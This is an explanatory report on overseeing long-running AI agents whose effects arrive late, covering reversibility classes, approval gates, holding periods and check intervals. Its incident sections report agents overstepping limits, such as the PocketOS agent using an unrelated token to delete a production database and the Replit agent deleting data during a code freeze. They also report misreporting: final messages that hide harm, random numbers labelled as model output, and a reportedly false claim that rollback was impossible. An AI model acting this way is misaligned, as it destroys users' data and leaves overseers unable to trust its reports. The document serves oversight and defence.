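# Overseeing long-running AI agents whose earlier actions are still unfolding

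## Why an agent's effects can arrive after its decisions

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text) that carries out a task over many steps. It does this by calling software tools that can change things outside it, such as by editing a file, sending an email or issuing a refund. Some agents now work for hours with nobody watching. Much of what an agent does takes effect at once, but a payment may settle overnight, a scheduled job may run the next day, and a bad configuration may break something next month. Whoever is responsible for the agent therefore has to decide, before all the results are in, whether to stop it, undo its work or let it continue.

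Definitions of an agent vary, but most involve tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. The model only produces text. When it "sends an email", it writes a request for an email, and the software around the model, called the harness, carries the request out. The harness also passes the model information, runs its other tool calls and can halt it. (METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, calls it a scaffold.) Because a tool call has to pass through the harness before it reaches anything else, a rule in the harness can hold or refuse the call whatever the model has written, but only before the call goes through.

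The overseer is the person, team or automated checker responsible for the agent's conduct and able to correct it. That could be a developer with a terminal window open, or another model reading the log. Someone who reads a summary the following week and can't change anything is not an overseer.

### How long agents run unattended

There are several published figures for this, and people mix them up, because they measure different things.

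Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, its programming agent. A turn starts when the model begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The typical stretch of unattended work was therefore very short, at least in interactive sessions with this one product at the start of 2026.

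Newer figures come from Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) added up the time that all of one person's agents spent working in a day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee's total was 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile it was about 71 hours, equivalent to roughly three agents running around the clock. These totals don't show how long any single agent ran without a person checking on it. OpenAI's staff are also unusual users because they have no cap on how much they run, and people outside the company ran a good deal less. Overseers may also have to divide their attention among several agents. Nearly 29% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point in a week, while around two thirds of outside users never had two working at once.

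The evidence on single long runs is mostly anecdotal. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed one night in which agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another, over 14.6 hours, with the model working for only 26% of that time. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, a developer writing as rulestack described a single prompt that ran for 23 hours, with 22 long-lived helper agents. These are two people's logs, presumably written up because the runs were unusual, but they show that a run can now last longer than a working day.

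The most quoted number, the "time horizon" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long the model runs. METR estimates how long each task in a set would take a human expert, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR says explicitly that the horizon is not the time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon can be much longer than the running time. Anthropic set METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, beside its own 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes, while warning that the two aren't directly comparable.

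By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the task set provided too little information about work that long. METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Two other recent figures also measure tasks by how long they would take a person. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate from OpenAI, which says that agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help from anyone. Johnston and colleagues estimate that 25.6% of individual Codex users sent at least one request in May 2026 that would take a person more than eight hours, up from 2.1% in December. Their figure roughly measures how ambitious the requests were, and a model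 made the estimates from the text of the requests.

None of this covers what happens after an agent stops. A 45-second turn is quite long enough to schedule a job for next month.

### What stays behind when the agent stops

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes an agent's situation at any time *t* as a pair, (E, W). E is the epistemic state, which is the agent's context. This is the text the model works from, including its instructions, its own earlier steps and the results of its tool calls. Anyone who controls the harness can cut the context back to an earlier line, and the model will continue from there as if the later lines had never existed. W is the world state, the changes the agent has made outside itself, and these can be only partly reversed. For example, an email the agent has sent stays sent even if the line recording it is deleted from the context.

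Some of what an agent leaves behind can still cause actions later. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents whose stored records carry over from one session to the next, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) list task ledgers, open commitments, permissions, credentials and the triggers that set off later actions. They coded 435 works and found much more research on storing and retrieving such records than on governing or recovering them. They call rollback, which means returning an agent or its environment to an earlier state, the rarest capability.

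Suppose an agent acts at time *a*, its effect occurs at time *e*, and the overseer learns of the effect at time *d*.

- The consequence lag is *e* − *a*, the time between an action and its effect.
- The detection lag is *d* − *e*, the time between an effect and the moment the overseer learns of it.
- A pending effect is a consequence already set in motion that will occur unless someone prevents it. It exists only between *a* and *e*.

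The two lags cause different problems. A wrong price on a website has almost no consequence lag, since the next customer pays it, but it may take weeks for anyone to notice. A payment that settles overnight has a long consequence lag, and an overseer who spots the bad instruction in the afternoon can still cancel it. But because nothing has gone wrong yet that afternoon, there may be no complaint or error message to prompt anyone to look.

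### What an overseer can take back

The harm from discovering a problem late depends on the kind of action. Zhai and colleagues classify actions using categories from database theory, where engineers have long had to undo half-finished transactions.

A reversible action has an exact inverse. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting the file puts things back as they were. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some further action makes it good acceptably, at a cost: after a mistaken email, a correction. An irreversible action allows neither, and their example is a settled payment. (They have a fourth class for actions such as reading a file, which change nothing and need no undoing.)

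From this they conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If a compensable action conflicts with what the user wants, someone has to pay for the compensation. If an irreversible action does, the user's wishes can no longer be fully satisfied. A cleverer model doesn't help once the action has happened. The proof mostly restates the definitions, so the result isn't much of a discovery, but it seems right to take seriously their practical advice to change the tools, either by adding a way to cancel or by putting the irreversible steps last.

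Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public interface, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. That figure depends on the definition, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would classify as compensable. Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of long runs can include one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. The 55% is only an illustration, because real calls aren't independent (an agent that sends one email often sends many).

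### The shop at 9:40

In a hypothetical example, an online shop has made a pricing error that affects 1,000 customers. Its agent has to fix the price table, write to the customers and refund them, and it starts at 9:00. At 9:40 the overseer reads the agent's log and sees that the agent has misread the discount rule. By then the agent has done five things.

| Action | Done by 9:40 | Still pending | What the overseer can see |
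|---|---|---|---|
| Price table | Changed; a colleague has since edited 12 prices | Further orders at wrong prices | The current prices and the 12 edits, but not whether the colleague was working from the agent's figures |
| Emails | 400 of 1,000 sent | The other 600, if the agent carries on | Who has had one, but not who has read it or acted on it |
| Refunds | 400 queued, at $15 each | $6,000 settles at 18:00 | The queue |
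| Scheduled job | Set up | Reapplies the discount at 02:00 | The entry in the scheduler, for anyone who thinks to look there |
| Helper agent | Started | Whatever it does next | That it exists; its steps are in a log of its own |

Zhai and colleagues give each action one class, but in the shop an action's class can change. The overseer can cancel a refund without harming anyone until 18:00, after which it is a settled payment. The price table change can also become harder to reverse, because an inverse is exact only while nobody else has built on the result. When the agent made the change, restoring the old table would have put everything back. Restoring it now would also wipe out the colleague's 12 edits.

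Counting tools can mislead as well. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are reversible or change nothing. Excluding the helper, the agent used four tools to change things. Two were reversible (the table and the scheduler) and two were not (email, and refunds once they settle), so the ratio is 0.5. But if the table change counts as one action, the agent took 802 actions with those tools, and 800 of them were emails or refunds. Zhai and colleagues also use the ratio to derive a minimum for the expected number of irreversible actions in a run, but that minimum holds only if the agent uses its tools roughly evenly, which this one didn't.

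One decision the overseer faces at 9:40 is whether to stop the agent. Stopping it prevents the remaining 600 emails but doesn't affect the refunds or the 02:00 job, which are in other systems, and the helper will keep working unless the harness stops it too. The shop is therefore not in a safe state, a condition in which the agent can be left stopped without further harm. There is a case for keeping the agent running a little longer under new instructions, since its context holds the details of what it queued and where. But it has just misread a rule, and the overseer would have to trust it to read the new instructions correctly.

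The overseer must also decide what to undo and in what order. The refunds have a deadline of 18:00, eight hours and twenty minutes away. The overseer has until 02:00 to stop the job, which would otherwise make the price table wrong again overnight, even if someone had repaired it in the morning. The 400 emails need a correction, but it should wait until someone has worked out what each customer is owed. Someone also needs to discuss the 12 edited prices with the colleague. Cutting the agent's context back to 9:00 would be the easiest step, but it would fix none of this and would remove the agent's own record of the 400 customers it has already emailed.

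The last problem is how to judge steps before their results are known. The agent misread the rule, but not every refund is necessarily wrong, since some of the 400 customers may be owed exactly $15. At 9:39 the log could have shown hundreds of successful tool calls, and a reviewer who scored the work by that log might have passed it. Anyone using the log to decide how far to trust the agent tomorrow, or to train a model on what it did, could make the same mistake. The evidence will be much better by the next morning, when the payments have settled, the job has run and customers have replied, but the $6,000 will already be gone.

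## What incident reports show about damage, delay and recovery

The overseer of the hypothetical shop had more than eight hours between spotting the mistake and losing the money. In the best-known real cases, the damage was done before anyone could have checked. Other, far less publicized errors went on for months because nobody noticed them.

### Losses that took minutes

The fullest record concerns PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is the account of its founder, Crane, written the day after the loss. On the afternoon of Friday, April 24, 2026, a programming agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is used for safe testing. A credential didn't match, and the agent tried to fix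 this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request to Railway, the company hosting the data. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The request took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live production database.

Crane appealed to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but getting the data back took much longer. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could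 recover anything.

The customer has all its data again, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side. Tom's Hardware also reported a restoration "apparently in full", and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, dates the restoration to two days after the loss. Railway keeps separate copies for disaster recovery at another site. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, but he doesn't say whether the recovery used the offsite copies.

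So the usual short version, in which the agent destroyed the database and every backup in nine seconds, describes what Crane could see on Saturday, and it still circulates despite the correction. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, records the loss of all backups and a 30-hour outage. The 30 hours seems to be how long Crane had been waiting when he wrote his post. Mallett also says, wrongly, that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is another company's product and was only running Anthropic's model.

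For about two days, the people dealing with the deletion didn't know whether they could reverse it. Crane had to assume they couldn't, so he and his customers lost their Saturday to emergency work, even though the data later came back. Whether the deletion was reversible, compensable or irreversible, in the terms used earlier, depended on someone else's backup system and on the route the agent took. Railway's dashboard already held volume deletions for 48 hours, during which the customer could cancel them, while a request through its programming interface ran at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface, so a deletion there is now a pending effect for two days.

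The Replit deletion of July 2025 is less well documented. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replit's programming agent deleted the production database during a code freeze, after the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the user learned of it only once it was complete. According to some reports, the agent also wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible, but this is much less certain than the deletion itself. If it did, an overseer who believed such a message might give up on data that was still recoverable.

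Wang, Alam and colleagues also rebuilt the Replit incident offline, for a project called ROGUE-AI. In their version, a user asks for a repair to a broken search page. The software's ordinary tests recreate a table in the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes the live records. Current models did this in about half the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the records survived all 15 sessions. An order to change nothing doesn't help much if the agent doesn't recognise that running the tests is a change. But the result depends on the setup. Two commercial products, Codex and Claude Code, asked for permission in the same rebuild and did no harm in three sessions each.

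*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "'The database is destroyed. It's my fault': how an AI reported its mistake"; Antipov, 2026) summarises a developer's Reddit post about an incident in July 2026. The developer was reworking pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to its production database. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command first empties a scratch database to work in, but the agent had given it the production database, so it emptied all 22 tables. A few minutes later, the agent interrupted its normal progress reports to tell the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups held only part of the content. The developer could recover most of the rest from other sources, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

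A fourth well-known case may not be an agent incident. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. That contradicts the sources' account, even though giving an agent permission to delete a season would also be a human mistake. Wang, Alam and colleagues list the story among those that their sources contradict. Either way, the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so the loss was compensable, but the production team had to edit the whole season again, repeating months of work.

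There is a similar dispute over a thirteen-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service in mainland China. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute it to Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. Amazon has denied this and blamed misconfigured access controls, according to coverage that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite.

The agent's own account is not reliable enough to settle such questions. Crane quotes at length from a "confession" that the PocketOS agent wrote when he asked for an explanation, including a list of the rules it had broken. Some of it agrees with the log, but text that a model produces afterwards on request is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. In ROGUE-AI's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. The agent in the July 2026 incident raised the alarm, but developers can't count on that.

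### Errors that lasted for months

In all of these database deletions, the consequence lag was close to zero, and the detection lag, where recorded, was a matter of minutes. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe very different errors. They used session logs, working notes, code histories and later reviews to catalogue 28 incidents from four AI systems that their own group built for earth science between 2023 and 2026.

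One of the systems answers questions about the climate at a place the user names. Users' longitudes ran from −180 to 180 degrees, while the temperature data used a grid numbered from 0 to 360. For every negative longitude, the software chose the nearest grid number, which was always near the prime meridian, so anyone asking about the Western Hemisphere received plausible temperatures from the wrong continent. The defect caused no crashes and lasted about fourteen months before someone found it by inspection.

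Another defect in the same system lasted more than two years. A query for local wildlife sent latitude and longitude in the wrong order, so it returned species from the wrong part of the planet. The language model wrote explanations for even the absurd results. When a deep-sea fish appeared in an answer about an inland garden, the model explained that it "signals proximity to marine systems". Such answers repeatedly passed casual review.

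These two defects were in the data-handling code, and no agent decided to introduce them. They still matter for overseeing agents because the model's fluent explanation removed the clue that might have prompted a person to check. Other entries involve agents' own conduct more directly. After failed downloads, agents filled variables with random numbers and labelled them as climate model output. One system saved an incomplete data file under a name that indicated it covered the full period. This created a pending effect that nobody had scheduled, because later analyses would reuse the incomplete data until somebody removed the file.

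Detection can also be slow when an agent does something conspicuous. During an evaluation on June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal that it had no permission to use. OpenAI detected this on August 11 and disclosed it on September 24, according to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026).

| Case | Time before anyone noticed | How it came to light |
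|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Under 10 minutes | The founder found the data gone |
| Personal website, July 2026 | A few minutes | The agent reported it |
| Australian statistics portal | 54 days | The developer detected it |
| Wrong-continent temperatures | About 14 months | Inspection |
| Wrong-place species lists | More than 2 years | Inspection of the code |

When people noticed a loss quickly, something was visibly missing. In both earth-science cases, the system kept returning answers in the usual form, and there was no event for anyone to react to.

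A quick deletion can also stay hidden. ROGUE-AI includes a case in which an agent reorganised a user's documents while some of them were in iCloud, Apple's online storage. The computer held only empty placeholders for those files. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals, which destroyed the documents. In the rebuilt version, Codex and Claude Code both did the same in three sessions out of three, because the placeholders passed the user's own check. Somebody in that position might not discover the loss until they next opened a file. (A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, no longer makes this mistake in the rebuild.)

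### What the collections count

Individual cases can't show how common any of this is, and several groups have tried to collect them systematically. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and, after merging duplicates, ended with 487 records, each supported by a link and a verbatim quotation. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first reviewer's labels, so the check wasn't independent. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents.

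In 336 of the records, a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Of those, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning a real party suffered a real consequence. Many of the others are demonstrations of what an attacker could do.

Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the 24% as the chance that something goes wrong. The share depends mostly on how the events became public. Across all 487 records, harm occurred in 179 of the 202 that began as attacks in the wild or as failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 that began as researchers' disclosures or demonstrations. If security researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the 24% would fall to about 19% without any agent having become safer. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share from 24% to 40%.

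ROGUE-AI examines a smaller set of reports more closely. Wang, Alam and colleagues used AI agents to collect 253 reports, first published between January 2025 and October 2026, and to compare each with the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, date or model name, for a total of 244 verified incidents. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. About 30% of the initial records needed correcting, so the confusion over PocketOS seems fairly ordinary.

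They then tested whether the cause given in a report could produce the harm. For each incident they selected, they built two offline copies of the situation, one containing the hazard and one with only the hazard removed, and ran the same models in both. The quantity of interest is the difference

τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed).

If τ is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely for that model. Across 108 such pairs, covering 96 incidents, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. This is much better evidence about causes than a news story, because the task and the model are the same with and without the hazard.

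The project reports reproducing the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but the five current models reproduced it in only 57, or 53%. The other 39 successes came from later attempts, 23 with older or weaker models and 16 with amended versions of the rebuild. A success with an older model shows that the reported mistake was possible, but it is little evidence about the agents people use now.

ROGUE-AI's most useful result for an overseer may be that 62 of the 72 verified incidents of harm outside the laboratory involved no attacker. Of the 72, 32 were data losses. Typically the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard. In one incident, an email assistant had been told to suggest deletions, not make them. When the harness shortened the assistant's context to save space, the instruction was lost, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. This risk grows with the length of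 a run, because a longer run is more likely to outgrow its context.

Agents also tend not to stop themselves. According to 13 of the 22 incident reports in Bouke's review, the agent continued rather than stopping or escalating. But only one of the 22 events happened in deployment, and the rest came from evaluations, internal tests and training.

### Why there is no accident rate

Calculating an accident rate requires a count of harms and a count of the occasions on which harm could have occurred. The incident collections have an incomplete count of harms and no count of those occasions, because nobody reports the runs that go well. Kumar and colleagues note that safeguards that hold are seldom reported either, and for 390 of their 487 records the sources give no information on whether a safeguard worked. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls has the opposite limitation, since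 it counts actions but not accidents.

ROGUE-AI's 18% to 33% has a denominator, but the researchers deliberately placed a reported hazard in every session it covers. Estimating a rate for ordinary use would also require knowing how often agents encounter such hazards. For example, if an agent causes harm in 25% of sessions that contain a hazard, and one session in 100 contains one, the rate is one accident in 400 sessions. If only one session in 10,000 contains a hazard, the rate is one in 40,000. There is no published figure for the share of sessions that contain such hazards, and it presumably varies widely between users.

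Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Wang, Alam and colleagues found 63 incidents from 2025 that qualified for ROGUE-AI's tests and 136 from January to October 2026, and the number without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. By then, more people were using agents, for longer tasks, and journalists had learned to look for these stories, so both numbers could have risen even if agents had become safer per task.

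The collections also miss many incidents that are already public. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared entries with "agent" in the title from two large incident databases, 20 from one and 16 from the other. Only six incidents appeared in both.

### Why slow harms are probably under-reported

Incident collections probably undercount errors that surface late, though nobody has measured this directly. Before an incident can enter a collection, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an agent and publish an account. This is easy when an agent deletes a database, but harder when an error surfaces a year later. By then, people may have edited the data, the agent's log may no longer exist, and the person who finds the problem may take it for an ordinary bug. Even Kuznetsov and colleagues, who had full access to their own systems, describe their counts as minimums, partly because some session records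 no longer existed.

The collections' entry rules are reasonable, but they also make slow damage less likely to be included. Kumar and colleagues require a published source that establishes the event. ROGUE-AI's tests include an incident only if an action the agent chose caused the harm. A doubtful case of slow damage would often fail one of these requirements. ROGUE-AI's rebuilt incidents are also short. A typical session lasts 3 to 12 turns, depending on the model, and a program checks the result when the session ends. An agent that scheduled a harmful job for the following month could pass unless the program checked for it.

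Incident collections also miss slow harms because they cover a limited period. Suppose a collection covers two years in which agents cause harm at a steady rate. It can include nearly all the harms that people notice within minutes. A harm that takes 14 months to notice can appear only if the agent acted in the first ten months, so the collection would contain at most 42% of those. If the use of agents doubles every six months, and harms with it, most of the actions fall near the end of the period and the share drops to about one in seven. Failures to trace the cause would lower both figures further. The two earth-science defects lasted roughly 14 months or longer, and the people running the systems found them by inspecting their own code and records.

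Slow harms might still be less common or milder than sudden ones, since a long consequence lag gives people time to cancel an action before it does damage. The public records can't settle this because they rarely include relevant details, such as whether anyone could have undone the action. Kumar and colleagues wanted to analyse reversibility but left it out because too few sources mentioned it.

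## Choosing which actions need approval and when to check

An approval gate is a rule that holds an action until the overseer allows it. Because the gate is in the harness, it can stop an action before any damage occurs, but it also takes someone's attention. In the hypothetical shop, an overseer who approved every email and refund would answer 2,000 prompts, and would probably stop reading them long before the end. So the overseer has to choose which actions to hold and how often to check the rest.

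### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

A natural rule is to require approval for actions that nobody can undo and let the others run. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turns this rule into a scheme called Reversibility Classes, which assigns each tool call one of five classes before it runs. The scheme covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software.

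| Class | What it means | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its user can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access and passwords belong here | Ask each time |
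| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make it good | Never act without explicit permission |

R1, R2 and R4 roughly match the reversible, compensable and irreversible actions described earlier. R3 is for cases such as the PocketOS deletion, where getting the data back depended on the hosting company.

Exact restoration has three requirements, and they are strict:

- Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, before the change or through a version history.
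- Whoever is undoing the change must already be able to write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log might meet only the first requirement. The shop's price table would fail the third as soon as a customer placed an order at a new price, even if the agent had kept a copy of the old table. Emails to customers were compensable in the earlier scheme but are R4 here, because deleting or correcting a message doesn't make anyone forget it.

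The class depends on the details of the call as well as the tool. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can also invoke functions that write, so starting with SELECT isn't enough to put a command in R0. When a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class. A tool that the gate doesn't recognise gets R4, unless a trusted source has described what it does. This default will annoy people who connect new tools, but without it an agent could use a tool freely just because nobody had assessed it yet.

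An organisation can also lower an action's class by preparing a way to undo the action. If the harness backs up a private file and confirms the backup before the agent edits the file, the edit can count as R1. If the backup fails, the original class applies. A backup can't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure.

Scheduled jobs are harder to classify. The shop's 02:00 job is easy to delete before 02:00, which suggests a low class for creating it, but the rule about the worst effect suggests giving it the class of whatever the job will do. The gate checks only the call that creates the job. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their tests don't establish whether the gate can classify hidden downstream automation.

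### What the tests of the classes found

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools from 20 servers. They labeled 333 of the tools R0 and 115 R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft label for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. Sufi is a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools, so the matches aren't independent agreement. The comparison also doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knows which label was right when the two differed.

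The direction of the disagreement is still informative. The sample included all 31 tools with a draft label of R1, but only two of the final ratings were R1. Much of the difference came down to who might have seen a change and who would have to help reverse it. Once a reviewer asks those questions, very few actions seem to count as exactly reversible. (The same paper's recovery experiments also found a documented undo command that didn't restore everything.)

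The other main test replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted the points where a gate would have required approval. In 949 of the runs, researchers had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29. Their gate would have held all 29 actions for approval. A simple rule requiring approval for every write but no reads would have held 18.

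The 11 extra cases tell us more about web access than about reversibility, because they all come from a separate feature. Once an agent has read data, the gate treats a web request as a possible way for the data to leave and raises it to R4. If web requests count as ordinary reads, the gate holds 18 of the 29, the same as the plain rule.

The scheme also did not reduce interruptions. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have triggered 1,904 approval prompts, compared with 1,895 under the plain rule, or about 1.6 per run for each. The agent had originally completed its task in 770 of those runs, and only 119 of those 770 would have finished without a prompt. A rule that required approval only for the most severe actions would have cut the prompts to 1,087 but held only nine of the 29 attacks.

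The replay suggests that reversibility labels won't save an overseer much time if the gate prompts for R2, R3 and R4 in the same way, as this one does by default. The labels might be more useful for deciding which prompts to read carefully, but nobody has tested that. The replay doesn't show how a person would have answered, whether an agent would have found another route after a refusal, or whether the gate would have prevented any harm.

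### Searching for an inverse action

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a search instead of a fixed label. When an agent proposes a call that would change something, their gate looks for a sequence of further calls that would reverse it. It consults a handwritten list of which tool undoes which, along with the current state of the database. Each step of the undo gets a score φ between 0 and 1:

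- An exact inverse scores *w*, the list-writer's confidence in that entry.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating step scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* represents what is lost, such as a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible step, or one that affects the outside world, scores 0.

A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, φ(π) = min φ(*u*) over the steps *u* in π. The gate blocks the call if this score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. For example, if the confidence in a cancellation is 0.95 and the fee counts as a loss of 0.2, the step scores 0.76 and the gate blocks the booking. The gate never tests the undo, so a high score shows only that the list contains a way back.

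Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The largest gains were 0.11 to 0.18, for four weaker models on airline tasks. One of the stronger models scored 0.24 lower on shop tasks.

The search itself probably did not produce the gains. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues restricted the list to exact inverses. The airline list contains none, so the gate refused almost every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full list. A weak agent that makes many mistaken bookings scores better when its bookings are blocked, whether or not the reason for blocking them is sound.

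The shop results show the opposite problem, because the calls that the gate refused were mostly returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately request. Being irreversible is a good reason to ask someone about an action, but not to forbid it. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for confirmation, but they have no reliable results for it. None of their scores measures harm directly.

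### Making an immediate effect cancellable

Instead of classifying an action as it stands, a developer can change the action. A holding period puts a delay between the agent's decision and its effect, so that an immediate effect becomes a pending one. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is one example. There are several familiar forms:

- With a draft, the agent writes the email and a person sends it.
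- With delayed sending, the email leaves after an hour, say, unless someone cancels it.
- With soft deletion, the system hides a file at once but erases it only weeks later.
- With a staged release, a change reaches a few customers first and the rest later.

If nobody reviews a draft, it stays unsent, so drafting works as an approval gate that lets the agent continue with other work. A delayed email goes out even if nobody has checked it, so the delay protects only against errors that someone notices before it ends. In the shop, a one-hour delay would have kept all 400 emails from leaving before the overseer read the log at 9:40. No practical delay would have caught the climate system's wrong-continent temperatures, which went unnoticed for about 14 months.

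Holding an action for approval can also do harm. If the agent is correcting a wrong price, more customers pay that price while the correction is held. An agent may also carry on as though a held action had already happened, so that its later steps depend on an action the overseer might cancel.

For work on a computer's own files, the harness can even let an action run before anyone approves it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this helps. A standard command for cleaning up and rebuilding a program follows whatever instructions the project contains, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. An approver who reads only the command can't tell which it will do.

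The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there and holds back the output. A separate model then reads a short report of what the command changed, which files it read and whether it tried to connect to anything. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, Caper let a harmful outcome through in 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. It wrongly blocked 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The low rate of wrongful blocks matters as much as the low rate of harm, because approvers that read only the text tended to block both the dangerous command and its harmless version. YoloFS, an earlier system, also holds file changes in a staging area, but a person reviews the accumulated changes at the end.

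This works only while the effects stay inside the workspace. Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a payment, so Caper switches off network access during the trial run. Later effects are also harder to see, because the trial run can reveal only the setup for them. Caper instructs its approving model to look for anything a command has set up to run at a later build or startup.

### How often to check

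Gates and delays cover individual actions, but the overseer also has to decide how often to review the work as a whole. A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose the overseer checks every *n* steps and each check costs *c*. Errors arise at a rate of *e* per step, and each step that passes before the overseer finds an error costs *d*. Checking then costs *c*/*n* per step. An error arises, on average, halfway between two checks, so it runs for about *n*/2 steps, and the expected loss is *edn*/2 per step. The total is

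K(*n*) = *c*/*n* + *edn*/2.

Frequent checks make the first term large and rare checks make the second term large. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

*n* = √(2*c*/(*ed*)).

If a check takes 2 minutes, one step in 100 contains an error (*e* = 0.01), and each step taken before an error is caught adds 1 minute of repair, the best interval is √400 = 20 steps. Checking and repairs then take a total of 0.2 minutes per step, split equally between them. Checking every 10 or every 40 steps raises the total only to 0.25 minutes, so the interval doesn't need to be exact.

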